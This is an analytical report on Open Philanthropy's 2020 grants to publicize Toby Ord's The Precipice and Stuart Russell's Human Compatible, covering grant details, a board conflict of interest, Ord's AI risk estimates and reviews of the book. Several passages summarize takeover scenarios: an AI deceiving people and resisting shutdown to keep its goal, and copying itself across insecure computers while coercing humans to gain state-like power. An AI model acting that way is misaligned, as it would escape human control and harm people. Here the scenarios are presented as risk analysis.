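# Open Philanthropy's January 2020 grants to publicize The Precipice and Human Compatible

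## What Open Philanthropy paid for in January 2020

In January 2020 the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to publicize books that warn about advanced artificial intelligence. The first was $38,350 to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a British charity, for *The Precipice* by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. The second was $17,000 to Press Shop, a New York publicity firm, for *Human Compatible* by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell.

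Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its funds from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It "recommends" grants because it mostly advises other organizations that hold the money, mainly Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. Good Ventures lists many of the same grants on its own site.

Open Philanthropy and CEA both have roots in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. CEA runs conferences and an online forum for the movement and supports its local groups. Many people in the movement are longtermists, who see improving the long-term future as a key moral priority. They therefore worry a good deal about existential catastrophe, which is the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. The existential risk from a hazard is the probability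 that it leads to such a catastrophe.

Ord's book covers existential risk from all sources and gives unaligned AI (highly capable AI whose goals conflict with human interests) the highest risk of any single hazard, one in ten over the next century. *Human Compatible Out In Stores* (2019), an announcement from Russell's research center at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), summarizes the proposal in his book, which is about AI alone, as building machines that are uncertain about the human preferences they are supposed to satisfy.

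Open Philanthropy published a few sentences about each grant, one to CEA and the other to Press Shop. The January 2020 date comes from the Good Ventures foundation's listings, *Centre for Effective Altruism* and *Press Shop*. The "investigator" in the table is the Open Philanthropy employee who looked into the grant.

| | *The Precipice* | *Human Compatible* |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Toby Ord | Stuart Russell |
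| Recipient | Centre for Effective Altruism | Press Shop |
| Amount | $38,350, in two grants | $17,000, in one grant |
| Investigator | Claire Zabel | Daniel Dewey |
| Programme | Global catastrophic risks | Potential risks from advanced AI |
| Stated reason | CEA hoped the book would inform people about longtermism | To help with the expenses of publicizing a book on AI risk and possible solutions |

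Open Philanthropy gave different reasons for the two grants, despite the books' shared subject. It reported CEA's hope that Ord's book would "inform people inside and outside the EA community about longtermism", a reason that does not mention AI. Only the Press Shop award belonged to the AI programme. Different staff handled the two grants under different headings, and neither write-up mentions the other grant, so there is no sign of a joint campaign.

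### The money for The Precipice

Open Philanthropy lists 22 awards to CEA from 2017 to 2024, and this one, at $38,350, is the smallest. The 2020 award for general support and community building was $4,146,795, more than a hundred times as much. The list records the full $38,350 as a single entry for *The Precipice*, so it doesn't show how the money was divided between the two grants.

In the write-up, Open Philanthropy did not explain why it made two grants for one book, which could mean a top-up or two separate jobs. It also did not say what CEA would buy with the money, such as a publicist's time, advertisements or events. Beyond the hope about longtermism, it gave no expected result that anyone could check afterwards, such as a number of readers, reviews or sales. A short write-up is understandable for a grant of this size, but it leaves outsiders with very little to judge the grant by.

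The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2021* (2021) helps a little, because it lists a restricted fund called "The Precipice". A restricted fund holds money that a charity may use only for a particular purpose, because donors set that condition or because the charity raised the money for that purpose. The fund started at zero in July 2019, and over the next twelve months it received £298,399 and CEA spent £200,199. In the year to June 2021 it received another £14,428 and CEA spent £54,313, which left £58,315.

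These sums are much bigger than Open Philanthropy's award. At about $1.30 to the pound, roughly the rate in January 2020, $38,350 was just under £30,000. Even if all of it went into this fund, about nine-tenths of the fund's income over the two years came from elsewhere. The fund may have covered more than promotion, so the £254,512 that CEA spent from it was not necessarily all for publicity. But CEA had far more money for work connected with the book than these two grants supplied, which makes it harder to credit any particular review or interview to Open Philanthropy.

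Nothing in the two awards suggests that Press Shop also worked on Ord's book, whether paid by CEA or by someone else, and there is a faint hint that a different firm did. An old version of the website of the publicity firm DEY. has a *Clients* page that includes Ord in a long list of authors and describes him as a moral philosopher at Oxford and a fellow of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research institute there. The entry doesn't give a book title, a date or who paid. DEY. may have worked on *The Precipice*, but the list doesn't establish that, much less that Open Philanthropy's money went to the firm.

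### Who sat on CEA's board

A more awkward omission is that Ord was a trustee of the charity that received the money to promote his book, as was Zabel, who investigated the grants for Open Philanthropy.

When Open Philanthropy made the award, the recipient's three trustees were the book's author (Ord), Open Philanthropy's own investigator (Zabel) and the philosopher William MacAskill. The charity's trustees are also its company directors, so their dates appear in Britain's official company register, Companies House. *Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)* covers the same legal entity under a later name; the register recorded the change from "Centre for Effective Altruism" in August 2022. Ord was a director from February 2012 to July 2022. Zabel joined on 18 July 2019, about six months before the award, and left in March 2024. A fourth trustee, Owen Cotton-Barratt, joined on 24 March 2020.

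Neither connection appears in Open Philanthropy's write-up of the award, although CEA staff reviewed the text before publication. Both connections were public, but a reader would have had to know to look for them. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Toby Ord*, a short profile on the charity's site, gives Ord's role as "Trustee, CEA UK" and mentions *The Precipice* a few lines later. Ord also mentioned being one of the three founding trustees in a comment under Rose and lincolnq's *Nick Beckstead is leaving the Effective Ventures boards* (2023). Anyone could look up Zabel's seat on the company register.

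This overlap is probably not a serious problem. Funders often take seats on the boards of charities they support, and Zabel was not the first person from Open Philanthropy on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Nick Beckstead, another founding trustee, went to work for Open Philanthropy and remained on CEA's board until April 2019. When somebody later asked about a much larger grant to CEA, Zabel replied that the leaders of both organizations knew about her two roles. According to CEA, its trustees, including Ord and Zabel, received no pay for that role in the year of the award. The grants were also tiny compared with what Open Philanthropy already gave CEA.

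Independent review of the proposal would usually be reassuring in such a case, but the write-up identifies nobody at Open Philanthropy except Zabel. According to Coefficient Giving's *Claire Zabel*, she ran the Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building team from 2018 to 2024, and Open Philanthropy files the award under that team's programme. Colleagues may well have checked the decision. The write-up should have included a sentence about the two board seats, and leaving it out is a real defect, though it is not evidence that anyone acted improperly.

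### The money for Human Compatible

The other award went directly to a publicist, Leah Paulos, a former magazine editor who moved into book publicity in 2006 and founded Press Shop PR in 2012. By the time of Writerscast's *Publishing Talks Interview with Leah Paulos Press Shop PR*, the firm had worked on campaigns for more than 300 authors, including Timothy Snyder for *On Tyranny* and the congressman John Lewis for *March*. It advertises help in getting reviews, interviews, profiles, excerpts and opinion pieces. In *We Focus on Your Book*, Press Shop says that publishers' own publicists have too many titles, while it takes on a limited number each season. It also lists places where it has found coverage for authors, such as *The Daily Show*, *The New York Times* and *The New Yorker*. Because the list is advertising, it shows the kind of outlets Press Shop aims for but is little evidence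 of how a typical campaign turns out.

Open Philanthropy had already supported Russell's work with one of its larger grants. In August 2016 it recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch CHAI at Berkeley, with Russell in charge. It expected the center to help researchers learn about AI safety and perhaps build careers in it, and it hoped that a well-funded center at a major university would give the subject a secure place within mainstream AI research. Open Philanthropy knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic more focused than Russell on reducing the risks of advanced AI, and it considered him an effective communicator with a good reputation in the field.

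That last judgment makes the Press Shop award easy to understand. If Open Philanthropy thought Russell was unusually good at explaining a danger it cared about, $17,000 to bring his book to more journalists was a cheap addition, about a third of one percent of the 2016 grant. Open Philanthropy described the award as following its support for CHAI in August 2016 and November 2019. But it did not say that Russell's skill as a communicator was the reason, and the phrase "effective communicator" comes from a decision made more than three years earlier.

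The 2016 write-up is much more detailed than the Press Shop one. In it, Open Philanthropy discussed the center's budget and Russell's other sources of money. Russell thought that with full funding the center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year, and eventually about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy also recorded a forecast, a 50% chance that in two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with one or more of its technical advisers. Anyone could later check at least the spending part. The Press Shop write-up contains no forecast, no budget and no description of the work. A $17,000 grant hardly needs several pages of analysis, but a line on what the firm had agreed to do would have helped.

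The timing is puzzling for *Human Compatible*, which came out on 8 October 2019, as CHAI announced, three months before the award date. Ord's book did not appear until March 2020, after the award. Open Philanthropy might have been covering the cost of a campaign that Press Shop had already run around the launch of *Human Compatible*, or paying for new publicity in the new year. The parties may also have agreed on the money well before January and taken a while to finish the paperwork. CHAI's launch announcement directed press enquiries to a member of staff at Berkeley, but that does not settle when Press Shop started, because a university contact and an outside publicist can work on the same book.

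### Later money for copies and essays

After the promotion grants, Open Philanthropy recommended money to reimburse the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative for copies of *The Precipice* to hand out at its Stanford Existential Risks Conference. Zabel was again the investigator. This money bought books for people who had already chosen to attend a conference on the subject, rather than publicity meant to win media coverage.

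Open Philanthropy described a grant of "up to $24,000", while Good Ventures gives $9,931. Neither explains the difference. The most likely explanation is that $24,000 was the limit on reimbursement and Stanford claimed only $9,931 in expenses. If so, the smaller figure is what the grant cost. But this is a guess from the wording, so any total of Open Philanthropy's spending on the book should note both figures.

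Niharika Singh ran the Eon Essay Contest, in which people wrote about *The Precipice*. Open Philanthropy supported it with two grants totaling $240,000, more than six times what CEA received to promote the book in January 2020. The money was for prizes, contractors to read the entries, and copies of the book to mail to contestants.

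## How Ord reaches a one-in-ten risk from AI

In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. He puts the risk from unaligned AI at 1 in 10, more than all the other risks combined. This estimate made the book, which also covers asteroids and volcanoes, important to people who work on AI safety. The table gives all of Ord's figures, as Aird (2020) copied them into a public database of existential risk estimates.

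| Hazard | Chance of existential catastrophe in the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| **All natural risks** | 1 in 10,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
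| Other human-caused risks, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| **All human-caused risks** | 1 in 6 |
| **Total** | 1 in 6 |

We can tell that the natural risks are small because humanity has survived them for about 2,000 centuries. If they had carried even a 1% risk per century, the chance of surviving this long would have been about one in 500 million. Humanity has no such record with AI or engineered viruses, so there is less evidence that disasters from them are rare. In a podcast interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord agreed that this is part of the reason his estimates for them are so high. The podcast belongs to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity of which Ord was a trustee, so the interview was friendly, but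 the hosts did press him on the numbers.

### One half times one fifth

Ord confirmed in that interview that the 10% figure for AI is roughly one half times one fifth. He sees about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century. If they do, he gives humanity an 80% chance of staying in charge of its future, which leaves a 20% chance of failure.

Ord bases the 50% mostly on expert opinion. In an extract from the book published in the science magazine Nautilus, he cites a 2016 survey of leading AI researchers, who on average gave a 50% chance that AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. Ord's hundred years run to about 2120, so his 50% is cautious if the survey's forecast is accurate. Aird notes, however, that the respondents' answers about timing shifted with small changes in the wording of the questions, which is some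 reason to doubt the forecast.

The 20% needs more argument, because a system could be far cleverer than people and still do what they want. Ord starts by noting that humans decide what happens to chimpanzees and blackbirds because humans are better at thinking, communicating and working together. An AI that surpassed people at these things would take away the advantage that keeps humans in control. Whether that ends badly depends on the system's goals, and Ord points out that the researchers trying to align AI with human values find it extremely difficult and are not very hopeful.

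He also relies on an older argument about agents that single-mindedly pursue a goal. People could stop such an agent from achieving its goal by switching it off or changing the goal, so almost any goal gives it a reason to deceive people and take control from them. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he would be much less concerned without this argument and the analogy with human intelligence.

But neither of them produces the 20%, which Ord did not calculate or take from a survey. In the interview, he suggested that a reasonable estimate of the chance of humans losing control, given such AI, could lie anywhere between 5% and 95%. Multiplying that range by his 50% gives an overall risk between 2.5% and 47.5%.

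Koehler suggested that people might refuse to switch on an AI system that was so dangerous. Ord thought this was less reassuring than it sounds, since governments built nuclear arsenals partly because the weapons were so destructive. He also expected the size of the danger to remain uncertain. Some people might put it at 50% and others at 2%, and those with the low estimates would be the ones to go ahead.

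Losing control would be an existential catastrophe only if people could not get it back. Ord thinks a capable system could entrench itself without any robots. It could copy itself onto millions of poorly secured computers, then pay, threaten or entice people into doing physical work for it. Hitler and Stalin each started with the power of one person and, by acting through others, came to command a large share of the world's military power. Ord imagines an AI building something like a vast criminal underworld until it had the power of a state and was almost impossible to eradicate.

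Ord told the hosts that he was not claiming AI was an extinction risk, since a badly misaligned system might find humans interesting enough to keep. He would still call that outcome an existential catastrophe, because the system's goals would determine humanity's future. He also dates a catastrophe from the point of no return, which could come well before anyone dies.

In the book, Ord concentrates on an AI system seizing control, which he finds the most plausible route to catastrophe. He also mentions people gradually handing over more and more power to AI, and deliberate misuse of very powerful systems, but he doesn't make clear whether the 1 in 10 includes these two scenarios.

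### What the figure assumes

Ord's estimates already allow for humanity acting to reduce the danger. If people mostly kept ignoring these hazards, he would put the total risk at about 1 in 3. He roughly halves that figure because he expects alarming near misses, and warnings from people already worried, to prompt a response. A reader who accepts the rest of his argument but expects governments to respond weakly would therefore consider his estimates too low.

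Ord describes the figures as showing the right order of magnitude, and writes that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For AI, that is a range of about 3% to 30%. He also says in the book that someone who puts the risk at 1 in 100, well below that range, is not so far away from him. A 1 in 100 risk has odds of 1 to 99 and a 1 in 10 risk has odds of 1 to 9, so moving from the first to the second takes evidence about 11 times as likely to turn up if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Three or four heads in a row are about that strong as evidence that a coin has two heads. Ord's point is fair, but equally strong evidence in the other direction would move him down to 1 in 100.

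### Combining the risks

To get from the separate rows to a total, multiply the chances of surviving each hazard. The chance of surviving AI is 0.9, for engineered pandemics it is 29/30, and so on. Asteroids and exploding stars are too unlikely to affect the result at this precision, so the sum is:

0.9 × 29/30 × 29/30 × 0.98 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.9999 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.822

That leaves a 17.8% chance of catastrophe, or 1 in 5.6, which is close to Ord's 1 in 6. He rounded every input, so the small difference isn't meaningful. Without the risk from AI, the same calculation gives 8.7%. The total is about 12% if the AI risk is 3.3%, the low end of Ord's range, and about 36% if it is 30%, the high end.

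Multiplying like this assumes that the hazards are independent, meaning that escaping one doesn't change the chance of escaping another. They probably aren't independent, since Ord guesses that about a tenth of the total risk would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight each other this century, which suggests that war makes several of these catastrophes more likely. If the dangers cluster in the same possible futures, the total is lower than 17.8%, because a future with several catastrophes counts only once. The total must still be between the 10% from AI alone and the 19% you get by adding the rows, and the independence assumption affects it much less than the AI figure does.

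### Objections to the number

Many critics think that Ord should have started with a tiny probability, because the claim is so dramatic, and raised it only as hard evidence came in. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued in a series of blog posts, *Exaggerating the Risks*, that prominent estimates of existential risk are much higher than the evidence warrants.

Ord replied that a deliberately sceptical starting point may be useful in science, where it guards against false positives, but is a poor way to arrive at your best guess. He would begin with an overall impression and adjust it as evidence arrives. Koehler objected that this could make everything we know nothing about look terrifying. Ord agreed that there has to be some positive reason for concern, and said that for AI the reasons are the analogy with human intelligence and the argument about goal-directed agents. His reply seems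 right as an answer to anyone who insists on starting near zero, but it leaves his estimate dependent on impressions, and informed people's impressions of AI differ enormously.

In a response to the book, James Fodor put the existential risk from unaligned AI over the same hundred years at 0.05%, 200 times lower than Ord's 10%. According to Aird, Fodor considered only one route to catastrophe and warned readers not to take the estimate very seriously, since he meant it to show how far he and Ord disagreed. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, criticized some of Fodor's inputs and offered substantially higher ones. Around that time, Shah's own estimate of the risk of catastrophe from AI systems working against humans was about 5%.

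MacAskill, who sat on the Centre for Effective Altruism's board with Ord, raised a different objection. He put the total existential risk this century, from all causes, at around 1% or less. Humanity might last a million centuries, so before looking at any evidence, the chance that this century is the most important looks like one in a million, and the evidence that we live at a special time may be too fuzzy to raise that chance very far. Ord answered that it is a mistake to spread probability evenly over an arbitrarily long stretch of time. This is impossible for an infinite future, because the probabilities would not add up to one, and he thinks they should also tail off over a long finite future, which gives early centuries like this one a larger share. He admitted that the choice of starting probabilities matters unusually much here. In most of science, enough data eventually makes that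 choice irrelevant, but humanity can't observe its own existential catastrophe and then update.

This also adds to a more basic doubt about whether such probabilities mean anything. There are no past cases to count, and reaching 2120 without a catastrophe would not show that 10% was wrong. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that it would have been almost irresponsible to write a book on these dangers and call them only "serious" or "severe", because a reader could take those words to mean one in a million or one in ten. He distinguished his own estimates from the scientific ones and did not expect the book's arguments to compel anyone to accept his numbers.

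That is a good defence of giving a number, but a much weaker defence of choosing 10% rather than 2%. Ord more or less concedes this, since he said that 2% was "just not all that different" and would call for similar action. Similar figures from other people don't add much support. Aird warns that many of the estimators had probably seen one another's numbers or talked to each other at length.

### What Ord has said since

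In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk at an effective altruism conference, Ord reviewed the biggest risks but gave no new figures. He said the old ones were so heavily rounded that none had moved far. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. For pandemics and AI, he saw a great deal of change but no clear direction.

Much of the AI part of the talk was about language models. While Ord was writing the book, the leading work on general AI was on systems like AlphaGo, which learned by trial and error to beat an opponent, and he mostly described the danger from that kind of agent. Language models are not inherently agents. They have also been trained on so much human writing that they have ample information about human values, and the difficulty now is getting them to act on it. Ord added that models trained on human text might level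 off near human ability unless developers found a new approach.

Some of this reassurance is now out of date. Ord foresaw that people could build powerful agents out of language models, and developers have since done so on a large scale. They have also added a lot of trial-and-error training on top of the training on text, which weakens the reasons he gave for a plateau.

Competition had also spread from a few AI labs to the largest companies in the world, and Ord feared these companies would push the labs into riskier releases and make it harder to stop in an emergency. But governments had begun to take the danger seriously, and 28 countries and the European Union had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023.

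Ord also learned from the pandemic about how people respond to danger, which matters because his 1 in 6 estimate assumes that they will. He had written in The Precipice that a clear and present threat would unite humanity. Covid did that for a few months, and then the response split along national and political lines. Ord did not say that this had changed his estimate, but it makes his halving of the risk from 1 in 3 to 1 in 6 look somewhat optimistic.

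Ord told 80,000 Hours the following year that more had changed with AI than with any other risk in the book. In July 2026 he recorded another interview, published as *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), in which he lists 14 mistakes people make when predicting the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Timelines affect the 50% in his original calculation, which is the chance that AI will surpass humanity this century. Someone who is now certain that it will, but still accepts Ord's 20% chance of losing control, should put the risk at 20%. To go higher, they would have to be more pessimistic than Ord about alignment.

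### How other estimates compare

Expert surveys tend to give lower estimates. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) reports a survey of 738 AI experts in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect on humanity, with extinction as the example. That is half of Ord's figure, for an at least loosely similar outcome. But the question set no deadline, while Ord's estimate covers only a hundred years, so the experts were more optimistic than the two numbers suggest. In an earlier survey, AI experts who were asked to assume that human-level machine intelligence will exist at some point gave an average chance of 18% for an existential catastrophe, according to Aird. That is closer to Ord's comparable estimate of 20%, which also assumes that such AI arrives. However, a few very high answers may have raised the survey average.

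The philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the question into more steps than Ord did. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of a chain of premises and got about 5% by 2070, fifty years before Ord's cut-off. The estimate covers only catastrophes in which misaligned AI systems seek power, and leaves out people using AI to do harm. The extra steps did not make the estimate much more certain, since the result ranged from about 1% to about 40% with low and high values for the premises. Carlsmith also wrote that the central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending partly on mood, and later raised the estimate to above 10%.

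*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists individual guesses ranging from 0% (Yann LeCun) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky), with Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano at about 50% and the heads of several leading AI companies at about 10% to 25%. The list comes from PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, and the people on it were not all answering the same question. The paper also cites Ord's 1 in 6 as a chance of human extinction by 2100, which gets both the outcome and the date wrong.

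## The book's launch and reception

*The Precipice* came out in Britain on 5 March 2020 and in the United States on 24 March. Between those dates the World Health Organization declared Covid-19 a pandemic, and Britain went into lockdown the night before the American edition appeared. The pandemic stopped Ord from touring to promote the book and dominated the newspapers that might have covered it.

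Some of the promotion took place online instead. The forum moderator Aaron Gertler used *AMA* ("ask me anything") to collect questions from effective altruists, and Ord recorded answers for a virtual conference. The Centre for Effective Altruism put the video on its YouTube channel. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American group that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, hosted a virtual discussion, *Toby Ord on "The Precipice"*.

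The pandemic also made the book topical. In April, a short notice in the New Yorker called it "a book that seems made for the present moment", a line quoted on the book's website. The introduction to Vox's podcast interview, *Toby Ord on existential risk, Donald Trump, and thinking in probabilities* (2020), called the coronavirus a reminder that unlikely disasters do happen. Undark's reviewer (2020) found it "somewhat surreal" to spend that spring and summer reading about whether civilization can last for millions of years.

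But Ord rates engineered pandemics as far more dangerous than natural ones, so Covid was not the kind of disaster he worries about most. Europe recovered even from the Black Death, which killed between a quarter and a half of its people.

### Coverage that came from promotion

Only one review of *The Precipice* has a clear link to the book's publicity. Scott Alexander, who reviewed it on his blog Slate Star Codex, wrote that Ord's PR person had asked for help spreading the word. Alexander didn't name the publicist or say who was paying, so this doesn't show that Open Philanthropy's money was involved.

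Alexander already admired Ord's work on global poverty and was easy to win over, but he had expected an alarmist book. Instead, he lowered his estimates of several risks because Ord repeatedly refuted bad arguments for panic, such as the claim that there are enough nuclear weapons to destroy the world many times over. Alexander usually distrusts very small probabilities because the model behind them may be wrong, but he made an exception for Ord, who allows for that possibility. He complained that the first sixty pages spend too long arguing that it would be bad if everyone died, and that the section on pandemics felt rushed. Gertler reposted the review for effective altruists on 9 April, according to the list of posts on EA Forum's *The Precipice* page.

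The movement also promoted the book through its own channels. On publication day, van der Merwe (2020), who had worked on the book with Ord for 18 months, asked readers of *Toby Ord's 'The Precipice' is published!* to talk about the book with friends, share quotes, and review it on Amazon or Goodreads if they enjoyed it. Giving What We Can, the society of donors that Ord founded, sent its members the news, and 80,000 Hours published its long interview two days after publication. These efforts cost little and mostly reached people who were likely to hear about the book anyway.

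The Guardian published an extract on pandemics, and Toby Ord's *Media* page lists it among the recommended starting points. Newspapers need permission to print extracts, so someone representing the book must have agreed, but that could easily have been the publisher. The page also mentions more than a hundred media appearances, but that figure covers Ord's work in general, so it doesn't measure publicity for the book.

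The only hint of a campaign in the newspaper reviews is their timing. The Evening Standard's review appeared on publication day, the Spectator's two days later and the Sunday Times's the day after that. This suggests that the critics had advance copies, but publishers routinely send those out even without a grant.

### Newspapers and magazines

These early reviews were positive. David Sexton, the Evening Standard's critic, called the book a "startling and rigorous contribution" that deserved to be as widely read as *Sapiens*. Hachette Book Group uses the passage to promote the book on its page for *The Precipice*.

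In *How close is humanity to destroying itself?*, Chivers (2020) praised Ord for loving humanity and wanting it to thrive, when it would have been easier to treat people as vandals. Chivers had written a book on a similar topic but still found new stories in *The Precipice*. In one, an American captain on Okinawa refused an order to launch nuclear missiles during the Cuban Missile Crisis because the order did not fit the alert level. Chivers was less impressed by Ord's solutions, which he found "woolly" at times. Ord recommends prudence and caution, but it isn't clear what governments should do differently.

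Bryan Appleyard of the Sunday Times thought Ord's analysis of the science was exemplary but was sceptical of some of the moral philosophy, and he wrote, "I doubt that it can redirect humanity away from its self-destructive ways". He described the book as "dense and often thrillingly written". Intelligence Squared's *Safeguarding Humanity* page, which advertised a talk by Ord, shortened this to "Thrillingly written" and left out Appleyard's reservations. Such trimming is normal for blurbs, but it makes them a poor guide to what critics thought.

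The reviewer for The Irish Times called Ord's hypothesis "relentlessly upbeat" and was not entirely convinced that new technologies may pose much greater risks than the familiar ones. In *Approaching the Precipice*, a post introducing the review, the reviewer disagreed with how Ord assesses and ranks the dangers.

Vox and the Irish Times reviewer also misreported Ord's 1 in 6 as the chance of human extinction by the end of the century, leaving out catastrophes that people survive. Hazel (2020) came closer in *In Optimism Lies Urgency*, mentioning unrecoverable collapse and "the coming century". People who knew the book only from the less careful coverage would have thought Ord considered extinction more likely than he does.

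### Whether survival is always better

Philosophers wrote some of the most searching reviews. They mostly liked the book but doubted that its moral case was as secure as Ord suggested. Ord thinks humanity should first make itself safe and then spend a long time, which he calls the Long Reflection, working out what kind of future would be best. He thinks most ethical disputes can wait until then.

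He offers five reasons to put survival first:

- A catastrophe could make people alive today suffer and die.
- It could prevent trillions of good lives, along with future art and discoveries.
- It would waste what earlier generations sacrificed to build civilization.
- A prudent species would protect its own future, as a prudent person does.
- Humans may be the only rational beings in the universe.

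Pummer (2020), reviewing *The Precipice* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, replied that some ethical questions can't wait, because they affect whether preventing extinction is good. One is whether to accept the procreation asymmetry, the view that it is bad to create someone whose life is not worth living but not good to create someone whose life is worth living. If humanity survives, there will be many people of both kinds. Someone who accepts the asymmetry may think that the miserable lives count against survival and that the happy ones can't make up for them. On that view, a peaceful extinction would be better than survival.

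Pummer also considers the view that causing harm is worse than allowing it. On this view, deflecting an asteroid would make humanity partly responsible for the miserable lives that follow, while doing nothing would only allow everyone to die. Pummer's point is that a standard moral principle gives a reason to leave the asteroid alone, absurd as that may seem, so the ethical agreement Ord appeals to is narrower than it looks.

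In the book, Ord suggests two answers to the asymmetry. One is that our descendants might be able to relieve the suffering of alien species. Pummer points out that this relies on a small chance of doing an enormous amount of good, and philosophers disagree about how much such chances should count.

Ord's better answer is that survival keeps humanity's options open. Nobody can be certain that the asymmetry is correct, and if future people become convinced of it, they can still choose to die out, whereas extinction can't be reversed. But Pummer notes that survival could also trap humanity in a permanent dystopia that it couldn't escape even through extinction. This weakens Ord's argument but doesn't defeat it. Much depends on how likely such a dystopia is, which Pummer doesn't estimate.

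Nearly everyone agrees that a permanent dystopia would be terrible, and Pummer thinks it makes up a larger share of the risk from AI than of the risk from other hazards. So a reader who thinks extinction might be acceptable could still agree with Ord about the importance of AI.

Sand (2021), writing about *The Precipice* in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, objected to Ord's use of the word "potential". Ord thinks extinction would deprive humanity of its potential, much as an early death deprives a person of a future. But Sand argued that humanity as a whole doesn't have wishes, and that it has the potential for totalitarianism as well as for flourishing. The objection to the word isn't very damaging, since Ord plainly means the potential for a good future. Sand's more serious objection is that Ord can't put survival first and decide later what would make it worthwhile. This is close to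 Pummer's objection, and Ord's best reply is the same argument about keeping options open.

Sand also disputed Ord's claim that people neglect extinction, citing the scholar Eva Horn's argument that imagining the end of humanity is more popular than ever. That may be true of culture, but Ord is also talking about money. The Biological Weapons Convention has a smaller annual budget than an average McDonald's restaurant.

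### How much to sacrifice

Jim Holt, in The New York Review of Books in February 2021, admired Ord and much of The Precipice but thought Ord had avoided the awkward question of how much people should give up for the distant future if it matters as much as the present.

Holt illustrates the problem by supposing that every century of civilization has the same value, V, and that the chance of catastrophe stays at 1 in 6 per century. The chance of still being around falls by a sixth each century, so the expected value of the future is:

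V × (1 + 5/6 + (5/6)² + (5/6)³ + …) = 6V

If people permanently halved the risk to 1 in 12, the expected value would double to 12V. If only natural risks remained, at about 1 in 10,000 per century, the expected value would be 10,000V. Each halving adds more value than the one before, so humanity can never do enough. Holt concludes that a theory with such unlimited demands is probably mistaken somewhere.

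These gains are so large because Holt assumes that the reductions last forever. If people halved the risk for this century only, and it then went back to 1 in 6, the expected value would rise from 6V to just 6.5V. Eliminating this century's risk would raise it to 7V. But this reply doesn't help Ord much, because he hopes that humanity can make itself safe for good.

Holt does not object to Ord's practical recommendation, which is modest. The world spends less than a hundredth as much on preventing its technological self-destruction as it does on ice cream, and Ord suggests spending at least as much on prevention as on ice cream.

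Holt's alternative comes from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who argues that many of the things people do now, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would seem pointless if humanity were about to end. This gives people a selfish reason to protect the next several generations without requiring unlimited sacrifices. But it gives them hardly any reason to care about a catastrophe ten thousand years away.

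In *Defending the far future*, written for Australian Book Review, Robert Sparrow (2020) worried that concentrating on extinction would distract people from lesser disasters, especially climate change. Ord thinks humanity would probably survive even 20°C of warming, though he calls it an "unparalleled human and environmental tragedy". Sparrow found this "small comfort" given the damage that about 1°C has already done.

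In *Book Review*, for the journal Risk Analysis, Baum (2022) similarly thought Ord focused too much on the most extreme scenarios, and also found him too confident in civilization's resilience. The second criticism is easier for Ord to accommodate, because if civilization is more fragile than he believes, he can raise his estimates for nuclear war and climate change without changing the rest of his framework. Academic interest continued into late 2022, when the journal Bioethics ran a two-page review, *The precipice* (2022).

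Sparrow also thought Ord was too timid about AI. Ord recommends proceeding with caution and suggests that a ban wouldn't work, because a few rogue developers could ignore it. Sparrow answered that they could ignore regulations too. That reply seems hasty, because companies have less reason to break rules that let them keep most of their profits. But Sparrow is right that "proceed with caution" is a mild response to a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe. Ord's other reason, which Holt discusses, is that humanity needs risky technologies such as AI to flourish. Sparrow also hinted that writers on these subjects go easy on the companies that sponsor their institutes, but gave no evidence that this had influenced Ord.

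Baum and Sand also found the book weak on solutions. Sand thought Ord should have drawn on existing methods for steering new technologies, such as Responsible Research and Innovation, an approach meant to align their development with society's values.

### Boris Johnson's speech

At least one of the book's metaphors reached the United Nations in September 2021. Johnson (2021), in *PM speech at the UN General Assembly*, compared humanity to a 16-year-old. The average mammal species lasts about a million years and humans have been around for 200,000, which is like being 16 in a life of 80 years. He then quoted "the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord" as saying that "we are just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble".

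This was flattering publicity for Ord but little evidence that his main message had got through. Johnson was urging countries to cut emissions before the COP26 climate summit in Glasgow. He didn't name the book, and he mentioned AI only as a way to improve food production. He also warned that humanity would make the planet "effectively uninhabitable", which Ord thinks climate change is unlikely to do.

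It is also unclear whether the publicity campaign had anything to do with the quotation. Ord had already advised the British government, and Intelligence Squared lists the prime minister's office among the bodies he has advised. A speechwriter could have found the line in the book, in an interview or through someone who knew him.

### Sales

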